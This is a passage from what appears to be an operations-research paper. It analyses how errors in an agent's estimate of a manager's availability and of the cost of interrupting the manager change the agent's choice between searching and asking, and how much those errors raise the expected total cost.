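None of these scenarios changes the charge of 0.1 for notifying the manager or 0.5 for an answer, so the test doesn't measure what happens when the company misjudges the manager's effort. Errors in estimated availability do distort the price of the manager's time indirectly, because an agent expects to wait 1/a periods for an answer when the manager is available with probability a. In these sets, a was 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Underestimating a by 0.2, with a floor of 0.1, makes the expected wait 150%, 67% and 25% too long. Overestimating it by 0.2, with a ceiling of 1, makes the wait 44% and 29% too short in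 the first two cases and changes nothing in the third. The errors are much larger when the policy underestimates availability, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the gaps of 0.74% and 0.17%.

When the manager's availability was underestimated, the policy that ignores congestion did better than it did with correct values, and it also beat pairwise prices. This policy normally searches too little, a fault the pairwise policy doesn't have, and underestimating availability makes it search more, so the two mistakes partly cancel.

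The model can also show the effect of a wrong charge for interrupting the manager. In the paper's example of a single agent with no other work, the requirement is in the records with probability 0.6, and if it is there, a search finds it half the time. A search costs 0.1, each period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1, and the manager is available half the time. Suppose the true charge for notifying the manager is 8. The table gives the expected total cost if the agent assumes a different charge and keeps searching after asking whenever that is worthwhile.

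| Charge the agent assumes | When it asks | Expected cost | Excess over the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | At once | 10.48 | 37% |
| 3 | After one failed search | 8.56 | 12% |
| 8 | After three failed searches | 7.66 | – |
| 60 | After six failed searches | 8.44 | 10% |

When the true charge is 8, an agent that assumes 60 ends up with a total 10% higher than it should be, and one that assumes 1.5 ends up with a total 37% higher. Overestimating does less harm here because three extra searches add only a few periods of delay, while asking at once gives up a good chance of avoiding the notification charge. If the true charge were 1.5 and the agent assumed 8, it would search when it should ask, and its total would be 15% higher than it should be. If the true and assumed charges are both between 0 and 1.5, the agent asks at once either way, so the mistake has no effect.
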